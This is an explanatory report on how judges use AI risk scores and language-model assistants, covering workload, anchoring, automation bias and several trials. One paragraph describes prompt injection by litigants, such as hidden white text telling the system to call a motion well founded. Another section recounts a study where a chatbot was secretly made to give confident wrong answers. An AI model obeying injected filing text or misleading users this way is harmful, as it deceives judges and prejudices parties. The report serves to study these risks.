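# Judges reasoning with AI systems: mental workload, decision quality and manipulation

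## What does it mean for a judge to reason with an AI system?

An adjudicator is a person who decides a legal dispute or application, whether a judge, a tribunal member, or a court attorney acting for a judge. Adjudicators have always worked partly from material that others prepare, such as parties' briefs and law clerks' memos, and AI systems now produce some of it. A judge reasons with an AI system when the judge works partly from its output, such as a timeline, a list of precedents, a predicted probability, or a draft ruling, to reach a decision. The judge still makes the decision and is accountable for it, but may read less of the file, read it in a different order, or start from an opinion that no one at the court formed.

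### Risk scores and language-model assistants

Courts use two very different kinds of system that are both called AI. The first kind computes a risk score from a person's record to predict whether they will reoffend or fail to appear in court. American judges see these scores when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. The best-known scores come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a commercial product called COMPAS. Both use old and fairly simple mathematics, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research. The PSA adds up points for nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something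 close to a weighted sum.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the score as Ŷ_M = f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's own prediction as Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), which adds two things the score leaves out. U stands for what the judge can see but the data do not contain, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. The judge then makes the decision, and may weigh deterrence or retribution along with the risk.

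A language-model assistant is a tool, built on a large language model, that summarises, researches, recommends or drafts for an adjudicator. ChatGPT is a familiar general-purpose example, and legal publishers sell versions tied to their own databases. Engineers train the underlying model on very large amounts of text until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. The model then writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far. Likely sentences are often true, but not always, and the model sometimes produces a fluent falsehood, called a hallucination. In court work, this is typically a citation to a case that does not exist. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the official advice to judges in England and Wales, warns that wrong answers "are not infrequent".

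Legal tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first searches a collection of documents, such as statutes, judgments or the case file, and then writes its answer from the passages it finds, usually with links so that the judge can look them up. This makes invented cases less likely, but it does less to prevent wrong summaries of real ones. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, describes focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One judge had tried an AI tool on a familiar point of law. The tool identified the right case but summarised it as deciding the opposite, in language plainly taken from the judgment.

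Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, call the two families predictive and generative AI. (The article is unrelated to the assistant of the same name for judges in Pakistan.) The way the systems work leads to two practical differences. Researchers can partly check a risk score against what the defendant later did, but there is no later outcome against which to check a legal opinion. A risk score also uses a few fixed fields, while a language model takes in whatever text the parties have filed.

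### One motion from filing to ruling

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, described a hypothetical case to Wu in the Washington Post report *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. An employee has sued for age discrimination, and the employer moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to resolve the case before trial. Motions like this can come with volumes of evidence, including transcripts of sworn interviews with witnesses.

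Rodriguez would upload everything. His usual first step is a chronology and an outline of the parties' claims, and he estimates that the chronology alone would take his law clerks half an hour to an hour. He would then use the tool for summary and search, asking it to pick out any statements in the record that appear discriminatory. This is already more than clerical work, because whether a manager's remark about wanting "fresh energy" counts as discriminatory is close to the question the court has to decide. If the tool leaves the remark out, the judge may never see it.

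Judges also use AI tools for legal research and to prepare for hearings. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks her tool for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, has a tool analyse the parties' pleadings and report whether good law supports them. Before a hearing, Rodriguez may ask for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli, also in Florida, has used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just arisen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

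California judges often issue a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that the parties can then argue against. An AI system can write one, including the outcome and the reasons for it. Once the judge has decided, the system can also draft the final order or check a finished one for small mistakes.

### Before the judge has a view, and after

The same draft ruling can serve a different purpose depending on when the judge reads it. Rodriguez, Jessner and Patterson all say they decide before asking for a draft. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, waits until he has written the whole judgment himself, then uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies, as Law360 reported in *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). When Birss first used ChatGPT for part of a judgment, in 2023, he gave it a task whose answer he already knew.

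Help that arrives earlier raises the problem of anchoring, in which the first number or opinion a person sees influences their later judgment. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, an anonymous Los Angeles judge who had not used the tool said that even if you reject the AI system's tentative decision, "psychologically that has become your reference point". Some judges still want early help. One of the British judges said that a short summary of the papers with a suggested answer would save a tenth of the working day.

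Help from an AI system is not always safer after a judge has reached a decision than before. Another of the British judges pointed out that people who search material with an answer already in mind are prone to confirmation bias, whereas an AI system has not been told what answer the judge expects. That is an argument for using the system early, at least for search. Handing over the writing also has a drawback, even after the decision. A judge in the same study called thinking the result through a critical part of writing a judgment. A judge who only edits a competent draft may miss a flaw in the reasoning that writing it out would have exposed.

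Anchoring is only one of the risks, and it is distinct from cognitive load and automation bias. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a person's limited working memory. Reading a thousand pages of transcripts imposes a heavy load, which a good summary may lighten, though checking the summary also takes effort. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, as when a judge skips the transcripts because the summary looks complete. A judge who reads every page may still drift toward the draft, which is anchoring. Telling people to check their sources may therefore reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

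Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation on a question the judge would have answered correctly alone. This strict definition makes over-reliance hard to observe in a real court, because an observer would have to know both the right answer and what the judge would have decided without the tool. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so a judge cannot achieve it just by trusting every recommendation less.

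The last danger is prompt injection by the parties, which means placing text in a document so that an AI system treats it as an instruction. It can work because a language model receives the judge's request and the party's filing as a single sequence of text and cannot reliably separate instructions from material to analyse. A litigant could, for instance, add a line in white letters on a white page telling the system to describe the motion as well founded, and the judge would not see it. The English guidance has glossary entries for this "white text" and for hallucination, but none for anchoring, automation bias or cognitive load. It therefore defines problems with the system and the document but not problems in the judge's own thinking, although it does instruct judges always to read the underlying documents.

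### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Northwestern University. The researchers drew a random sample of 502 from the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied in December 2025. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any of the listed tools. The most widely used tool was the AI search built into Westlaw, a legal research database, which 38.4% had used at least occasionally, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

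What they used it for matters more here than how many used it. Legal research led with 30.0%, followed by document review with 15.5%. Just 1.8% drafted documents for filing with AI, which is two judges out of the 110 who answered that question. Five said that AI informed their decisions and two said that they used it to make decisions. So the judges who describe drafting rulings to newspapers are early adopters and a small minority, or were a year ago. (Rodriguez is a co-author of the survey as well as one of those early adopters.)

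The answers also depend on how the question was worded. When asked about particular tools, 38.4% of judges said they never used them, but 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work" when asked what they used AI for. Fifteen judges ticked that option even though they also reported using a tool, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this reflects an oversight or very light use. Perhaps some judges do not think of a search box in Westlaw as AI.

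With 112 replies, the 22.4% has a margin of sampling error of seven or eight percentage points, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to answer. In the figures for chambers, 39.8% of judges reported that others used AI for legal research. These figures are probably too low, because several judges did not know whether their staff used AI. Use has also changed since December 2025, with courts starting pilots throughout 2026.

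The most closely watched of these is in Los Angeles. Learned Hand, a start-up founded in 2024 and named after an American judge, sells an assistant built only for courts. It runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges upload the case file and receive a summary, research, analysis and a draft, with links to the source material. The Los Angeles County Superior Court gave about half a dozen civil judges access in early 2026, under a contract worth roughly $314,000 that runs into early 2027. The judges are to use it mainly on civil motions, including those for summary judgment, but the contract also allows its use on criminal motions to exclude evidence or seek relief after a conviction.

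It is unclear how much the tool has been used in live cases. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges in the pilot must review and edit a draft before adopting it, which suggests that the tool is used for real rulings. But a court spokesperson told CalMatters, a California news organisation, that the tests used motions already decided, and that the court was months if not years from using such a tool in its work. The contract permits use on both live cases and decided motions. The company told CalMatters that it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published any results. In neighbouring Riverside County, court attorneys mostly use the tool to draft research memos for judges, under a $10,000 agreement.

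The Michigan Supreme Court started earlier. According to Learned Hand (2025), the court signed a contract with the company in August 2025 after a test in which users compared the software's output with the court's own work from past cases, and it has used the software to review applications for permission to appeal. The company says its customers also include trial courts in ten states.

In June 2026 the government announced that it would test AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England. The tests would begin in tightly controlled settings outside the court (*AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, 2026). Officials likened the assistants to digital paralegals and ruled out any part in judicial decisions (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, 2026). The tools did not yet exist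 when the government made the announcement (New Law Journal, *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays*, 2026). Judges elsewhere in the system already had some AI help through the judiciary's pilots of transcription and document analysis. In October 2026 Birss set out the common position that AI may support judges but must not determine the outcome of a case (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026).

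Other countries have moved faster. Brazilian courts, which face one of the highest litigation rates in the world, are building their own generative AI systems, and some Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as Ferrari and colleagues describe. India was testing a research assistant for judges in July 2026.

### Overloaded courts and predisposed judges

The case for these tools starts with judges' workload. According to the company Learned Hand, the Los Angeles court receives about 1.2 million new cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, or some 2,000 cases each. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, recalls that when he was a law clerk, cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five spare hours to read the motions. Delay is also an injustice, and a judge with no time to read the file is a poor standard to hold an AI system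 to. Patterson adds that editing a draft always takes less time than starting from nothing. The British judges were wary of AI in many other respects, but they agreed that there are sometimes more documents than anyone could read.

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, can see AI saving time on repetitive work such as summary judgment motions, which cite the same cases again and again, but he objects to AI-generated draft rulings. He told the Los Angeles Times that when a law clerk proposes a position before the judge has taken one, it "greatly influences" the judge's final position, and he expects an AI-generated draft to do the same.

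The court replies that research attorneys and clerks have always summarised, analysed and drafted for judges without taking over the decision. But Hochman's example was a human clerk. If he is right, the old practice has the same flaw, and courts have tolerated it for generations. It is still disputed whether a machine's draft influences judges more than a clerk's does. It might, if only because a machine can produce one within minutes for every motion, including in courts where judges have no clerks and used to form their first impression alone. Or judges may distrust the machine's draft enough to read more carefully. Klapper answers that one can at least test a machine for bias. That is fair, but testing the machine alone would not show how its draft affects the judge.

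The British focus groups also suggest that the courts that most need help from AI may not be the ones where it is safest to use. Supreme Court justices said that they write their own judgments and intend to keep doing so, but would gladly hand over the tedious summary of facts, which are settled by the time of an appeal. Caseload pressure is greatest in the lower courts, where the facts are still in dispute and can depend on which witness is telling the truth. A judge who mostly hears such cases was firm that fact-finding should be left to humans.

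One participant proposed randomly assigning AI assistance to half the judges to test whether fewer of their decisions would be appealed. A colleague replied that collecting enough data would take 500 years.

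## How does AI assistance change the mental work of judging?

A judge can keep only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, and a case file may contain thousands. The educational psychologist John Sweller began developing cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some lessons are harder to learn from than others. The theory divides the mental demand of a task into three parts.

Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the case itself, which depends on how many things the judge must consider together. A claim against four contractors who all blame one another has a higher intrinsic load than a dispute over one unpaid invoice, however clearly the lawyers write. Extraneous load is the effort that the presentation adds without helping the judge understand the dispute, such as turning from page 12 to page 640 to see whether two dates match. Germane load is the effort that builds understanding,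 such as working out that if the second contractor's invoice is genuine, the first contractor's story must be false. Psychologists disagree about whether germane load is separate or just effort well spent on the intrinsic difficulty.

Distinguishing between extraneous, germane and intrinsic load is useful because reducing a judge's effort can help or harm. When an assistant puts scattered events into a chronology, it removes extraneous load, which helps the judge. If it also explains which contractor to believe, it may remove germane load too, and the judge may then arrive at the hearing with a conclusion but little grasp of what supports it. The intrinsic load mostly remains, because even if an assistant makes each step easier by presenting one issue at a time, someone still has to consider the issues together.

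Almost any AI assistant also gives the judge the new task of checking its output. The judge has to keep a statement in mind, find the passage it is based on, read enough of the surrounding text to understand the context, and compare the statement with the passage.

### What checking costs

The time a judge saves by using an AI summary depends on how much of it the judge has to check, so a court can infer little about that saving from the speed of the software. As an invented example, suppose a file takes 60 minutes to read, while its summary takes 5 minutes to read plus 3 minutes for each claim the judge checks against the file. Checking 12 claims brings the total to 41 minutes, which saves 19. Checking 20 brings it to 65 minutes, which is longer than reading the file. The summary saves time only if the judge checks 18 claims or fewer.

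A judge who checks only five of the 20 claims finishes in 20 minutes, and one who checks none finishes in five. But if exactly one claim is wrong, checking five at random will find it only one time in four. A judge with a good sense of where summaries go wrong will do better than random.

Checking can also become faster. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki et al., 2024) describes an earlier study in which two legally trained employees reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. When the software shaded the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary, the average review time fell from 148 seconds to 83, a cut of 44%. Shading the words that appeared in both texts saved no time. If each of the 20 checks in the example took 44% less time, the total would fall from 65 minutes to about 39. Two reviewers are far too few to settle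 how much time judges would save, but the result suggests that how long checking takes depends partly on the tool's design.

Checking the summary's claims does not reveal what the summary left out. A judge who confirms all 12 claims still has not seen the remark about "fresh energy" on page 300. The hour of reading also gave the judge a familiarity with the file that judges need when a lawyer says something unexpected at the hearing.

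### Highlighting beat summarising

Researchers cannot observe mental workload directly, so they estimate it by timing people, asking them to rate their own effort, or testing their understanding afterwards. Each measure can mislead when used alone. For example, a person may finish quickly because the material was clear or because they skipped part of it.

Nielsen and colleagues measured time and accuracy. In early 2022 they recruited 206 students from nine American law schools and gave each of them three complaints to read, with accompanying questions. Some questions had definite answers in the text, such as the state in which a debt collector had an address for service. Others asked for a judgment, such as whether the plaintiff should win. They randomly assigned the students to four groups: no AI, a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both. The highlighting was a by-product of the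 summarising model and put darker shading on the words that had most influenced the summary.

Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average (about 22 minutes). Those with highlighting alone took 941 seconds, about 30% less, and answered just as accurately. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The students with highlighting also rated the plaintiffs' cases much as the others did, wrote explanations of similar length, and were as likely to scroll to the end of the document. Summaries alone had no measurable effect. Highlighting and summaries together helped less than highlighting alone, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

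It is unclear why the highlighting worked. Students with highlighting did no better on the questions whose answers were highlighted, which suggests that it did not help simply by pointing to the answers. Among the third of the sample whom the researchers asked about confidence, students with highlighting did not seem more confident than the rest. In terms of load theory, highlighting may have made the page easier to navigate while still leaving the student to read it, whereas a summary is a second text to compare with the first. This is a guess, and the researchers did not ask students how hard the task felt.

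The result about summaries is easy to overstate. Each summary was a single sentence, such as "defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt", which could hardly help anyone find an address, whereas a modern assistant writes several pages with links. The summaries were also better than average. Two attorneys reviewed summaries of 100 complaints, and the researchers used only complaints from the 58 whose summaries both attorneys judged ready to publish. The students therefore had little need to check the summaries, and the experiment could not show what happens when one is wrong. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which owned the tool, under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom.

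### Less effort, but perhaps no better understanding

A newer study, *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), did ask people how hard they had worked. The researchers built a reading tool for people without legal training to understand Chinese court judgments. It turns a judgment into a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning, and a table showing which evidence the court accepted and why. Most items link to the relevant paragraph of the original text. Sixteen people each read one theft judgment of about 14 pages as an ordinary PDF and another of similar length with the tool. The researchers varied which format came first and which judgment appeared in each format.

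The researchers used all three stand-ins. Time to answer five questions fell from 14.7 minutes to 10.4. They measured effort with an adapted version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand and frustration. The average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.0 to 5.5, but their scores on the comprehension questions rose only from 7.8 to 8.8 out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

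So people felt that they understood much more, but the test could not confirm that they did. A larger study might well find a real gain. But a judge who chose a tool by how clear everything seemed afterwards would be relying on weak evidence of understanding. The comparison also gave the tool an advantage, because the researchers had checked its statements against the judgments beforehand. As in the highlighting experiment, there were no planted errors to catch.

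Afterwards, all 16 participants read a third judgment with the help of DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. This part always came last and used a different case, so its numbers do not show which tool is better. The interviews are more useful. One participant said that without first reading the PDF, they could not have asked the chatbot sensible questions and would have been "like a headless fly". Another described going back to the document as "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". For this participant, checking the chatbot's answers had replaced some of the analysis.

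After trying all three ways of reading, participants rated the plain PDF easiest to verify and the chatbot hardest. They also felt least in control with the PDF and most with JudgmentLens. At least for lay readers, feeling in control of a case is evidently different from being able to check it. Judges have read thousands of judgments and may need the diagrams less, though they too must find what they need in unorganised files.

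### The Minnesota trial

Law professors worry that a person who lets AI digest the material never really learns it. Earlier trials with law students could not test this, because they measured the work students produced while using the tool. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested realistic legal tasks and found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. Later tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). A model that reasons step by step before answering deepened students' analysis, and a RAG tool called Vincent AI did not add hallucinations.

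*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026 by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, reports an autumn 2025 experiment that tested how law students worked without AI after some of them had used it. About 100 upper-level students completed four tasks, which are described in *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an account by the consultancy Midwest Frontier AI that quotes the paper at length. First, the students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo setting out the rule they contained. The researchers wanted an unfamiliar subject, so they chose servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to an object when somebody sells it. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this memo and half worked without AI. Next, they all answered six multiple-choice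 questions without AI or notes. They then had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a new client's problem, again without AI, but they could consult their first memo. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The researchers had predicted that the AI group would do worse once they lost the tool. The AI group scored 50% to 70% higher on the first memo, as expected, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. But they also wrote better second memos, without AI. Schwarcz explained in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, that the advantage on the second memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that they retained this understanding.

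Some of the AI group's advantage may also have come from having better first memos, which students could consult while writing the second. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of understanding. On those, early AI use "did not diminish" comprehension, as Midwest Frontier AI quotes the paper, which is reassuring but not an improvement. The distinction matters in court because a judge writing in chambers can keep a good memo open, while a judge questioning counsel has to rely mostly on memory.

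Critics have focused on the trial's time limit. In the comments on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo, so the trial had merely compared AI-assisted reading with cursory reading. Schwarcz replied that the packet was 12 pages and under 5,000 words, that the team had tested the limit beforehand, and that students without AI used 69.46 minutes on average. The reader then asked how much of that time students had spent reading. Schwarcz did not know, but said the team had intended time to be a factor because lawyers work under deadlines.

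The average of 69.46 minutes does little to support Schwarcz's case. It shows that students worked hard, but an average that close to the limit also suggests that many of them reached it. The critic seems right that the trial does not show AI-assisted reading to be better than unhurried reading. But the trial may still be informative about courts, where judges often lack the time to read unhurriedly.

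The instructions also matter, because they required the AI group to read the sources themselves after uploading them and asking for a synthesis. The group then had to check the output and ask the model follow-up questions. They therefore read the file with a framework already in mind, as load theory would recommend for someone new to a subject. Judges who see an answer first may also drift towards it, but this trial did not look for that effect. The Minnesota team also did not test what happens when a judge reads only the synthesis.

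Results were worse on the last task, in which students revised their second memos with Gemini. Those with weak memos generally improved them, while many with strong memos made them slightly worse. Schwarcz guesses that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that blurred a precise point, and didn't notice because they knew what they had meant. This possibility is disturbing for judges, since changing "may" to "must" in a ruling can change the law. But it remains a guess, because no group revised without AI for comparison. Some of the pattern could also be regression to the mean, because a memo that scores unusually well has often had a generous marker and will tend to score lower the next time even if its quality hasn't changed.

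Schwarcz expects experienced lawyers to benefit more from AI than students do, because they are better at judging whether a piece of work is good. That is plausible, and it would apply to judges. Schwarcz has not been able to test it because three hours of 100 lawyers' time costs too much.

### When nobody does the checking

The calculations about checking all assume that people check. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this assumption in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny, and contrasted it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the whole.

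Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

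In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. They also rated their confidence higher than people working alone did (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

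The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. In the third, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. Under the time limit, participants who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the correct one themselves, but the limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice.

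"Surrender" is a strong word for what the experiments observed. Shaw and Nave counted it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, but a person might do that after thinking hard and finding the explanation convincing. Many would also have gone wrong alone, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to give anyway. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those occasions, so they adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of such puzzles. Yet their accuracy on those puzzles was only about 14 percentage points lower than without the chatbot. This suggests that roughly a third of the adopted errors were over-reliance in the strict sense, where the person would otherwise have been right.

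That is still a serious loss, and the confidence ratings may be more worrying for courts. Shaw and Nave did not report a measure of workload, but someone who accepts an answer without scrutiny would presumably rate the task as easy, finish quickly and feel sure of the result. A court that surveyed its judges about a new tool would record all three as benefits. Courts that collect ratings of effort therefore also need to test accuracy, preferably in a test where the tool is sometimes wrong.

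Judges have some advantages over people solving these puzzles, since they have professional training, give reasons in public and face lawyers who will point out mistakes. But a legal question seldom has an answer that a judge can verify in ten seconds, and judges get little of the feedback that helped in the third experiment. An appeal may take a year, and most rulings are never appealed.

Shaw and Nave drew their participants from a university laboratory and an online panel, and the other experiments used law students or lay readers. Nielsen and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which students and judges behaved differently on legal tasks, though they suggest that this difference may matter less for finding facts in a document than for deciding a case. Evidence from working courts includes time savings in the review of default judgments and sitting judges' reports of their own workload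 in Pakistan. A study that timed the same judges, asked them to rate their workload, and then tested what they knew about the file would be more informative.

### Losing the skill

The Minnesota result comes from an afternoon's experiment, so it is not evidence against a gradual loss of skill in judges who use an assistant for ten years, as Schwarcz acknowledges. In the American Arbitration Association interview, Schwarcz called long-term skill development the biggest risk, said there were no data on it yet, and explained that first-year students in Schwarcz's classes are not allowed to use AI at all.

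Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI system can make people perform worse without it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period might account for some of the decline in performance. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrower and more repetitive skill than weighing evidence. But unlike the experiments with students, the study involved trained professionals doing their real jobs.

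Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a way to measure such loss. They would test people periodically with the AI switched off and calculate a drift rate:

drift = (Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here Q_H is the person's unaided score, and t₁ and t₂ are the dates of two tests. A judge who scored 80 out of 100 at the first test and 74 two years later would have a drift of −3 points a year. Di Santi and Florida would also compare the joint score of the person and the AI system with the higher of their separate scores. If the judge alone scores 80, the AI system alone 85 and the pair 83, the judge does better with the system than without it, but the pair does worse than the system alone.

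Both measures are needed because good joint results can hide a decline in the judge's own skill. If the tool improves by five points while the judge loses three, the rulings may look better every year, and nobody will notice the loss until the system is down or gets an important case wrong. Di Santi and Florida ran their measures only in a computer simulation, which illustrates the definitions but is not evidence of how quickly real people lose skills.

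Courts could run such tests with fairly few resources. A few times a year, a judge or court attorney would summarise a closed file without help, and a colleague would mark the summary without knowing who wrote it. Courts would need to interpret the results carefully, because people have bad days and some files are harder than others. They would also need to run a first round of tests before the tools arrive, and courts already running pilots are losing the chance to do so.

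The danger is probably greatest for people who have not yet acquired the skill. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to lose less because their habits are already formed, though this too is untested. A judge appointed in 2010 learned to find the weak point in a record by reading hundreds of records. Many future judges are now clerks and junior lawyers, and courts and law firms are most eager to hand over to AI the work that taught the older generation.

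## Do language-model assistants make court work faster and more accurate?

Two studies from 2026 each tested an assistant built for a specific kind of court work. In California, law students used one to check debt cases, and researchers scored their answers against an answer key. In Pakistan, sitting judges used a chatbot for research and drafting, and researchers counted how many cases the courts closed. The Californian study is the better guide to accuracy because the Pakistani one took place in working courts, where there is no answer key.

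### Judgments that nobody contests

When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which decides the case for the company without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The company is often a debt buyer, which bought the debt from the original lender or another buyer. California law requires debt buyers to document their claims, but if the defendant is absent, only the court's staff can notice gaps in the documents. Staff review up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each and have more than a dozen requirements to check.

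Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that the court should have refused 4%, for instance because the debt buyer had sued too late or had not proved that it owned the debt. The court should have reduced the amount in 10%, and in 32% the debt buyer should have amended its papers first. Since 4% of 188 is only seven or eight cases, the true rate of judgments that should have been refused could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. At 4%, 30,000 requests a year would produce about 1,200 such judgments.

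To build the answer key, the team wrote guidelines with the court's judges and attorneys and trained law students to apply them. Three students reviewed each case independently, taking 14.1 minutes on average, and the team used the majority answer on each requirement for the key.

### Quotes checked against the file

The team then built the Default Assistant to help with these reviews. A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned, so software first converts the images to text and keeps the tables intact. It stores each page with a list of numbers that represents the page's meaning. For each legal question, the assistant retrieves the four or ten pages closest to it in meaning. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then picks out the relevant quotes and tables.

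Unlike ordinary RAG, the Default Assistant searches the original file for each quote before writing its answer, allowing for small differences in spacing and spelling. If it finds the quote, it replaces the model's version with text copied directly from the file. Otherwise, it discards the quote. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation based on the remaining quotes. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the page, usually with the passage highlighted.

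This makes an invented quotation very unlikely to reach the reviewer. But the assistant can still miss the relevant page or misread a genuine quote, for example by applying a payment date to the wrong account. Someone still has to check the recommendation, and the quotes make checking faster.

The team also tested the assistant for bias by changing defendants' names in 155 cases to names associated with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

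### The trial with law students

The researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which the researchers designed with one of the court's research attorneys, and then each student reviewed 12 cases. All the students had the case files and the same checklist of seven requirements, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to also see the assistant's recommendations.

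Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time for all seven requirements fell from roughly 5 minutes 45 seconds to 4 minutes 15 seconds. Earlier trials of general legal work with law students had mostly found gains in speed without clear gains in quality. The students' confidence rose by 2.2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

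The comparison uses 204 case reviews from each group, or 408 in total. But 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because nearly all the requirements were satisfied. Each group's 204 reviews covered 1,428 requirements, of which 89 were not met. Someone who marked every requirement as satisfied would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the students with the assistant and better than those without it. The number of unmet requirements each group found is more informative. The published percentages imply that unaided students found 67 of the 89 and assisted students found 75. Most of that gain came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it claimed in its complaint.

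Students had up to ten minutes per case, and if time ran out, the website recorded the unanswered items as satisfied. Because that answer was usually correct, the rule would have raised the accuracy of the group that ran out of time more often, presumably the unaided students, so the assistant's true effect on accuracy may be slightly larger than measured. But when an unanswered item was defective, the rule counted it as a missed defect, so students with the assistant may have found some of the additional defects because they worked faster rather than because they judged better.

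Court staff average four minutes, and it is hard to predict how the tighter limit would change the result. Unaided reviewers might miss more, which would increase the assistant's advantage in accuracy. Reviewers with the assistant might also check less. If both groups used all their time, the assistant would save no time.

Eleven cases had the most serious defects, which should have prevented judgment. Unaided students rejected 8 of these cases and assisted students rejected 9, while the court had granted judgment in all 11. This comparison is partly unfair to the court because the researchers selected about half the sample from judgments already granted. However, they drew the other half from requests for judgment, and the court had granted all of those too, including six with defects this serious.

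Law students without AI were much stricter than the court. They had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Los Angeles might achieve much of the improvement just by adopting the checklist, but every group in the trial used one, so the trial can't isolate the checklist's effect.

### One requirement worked through

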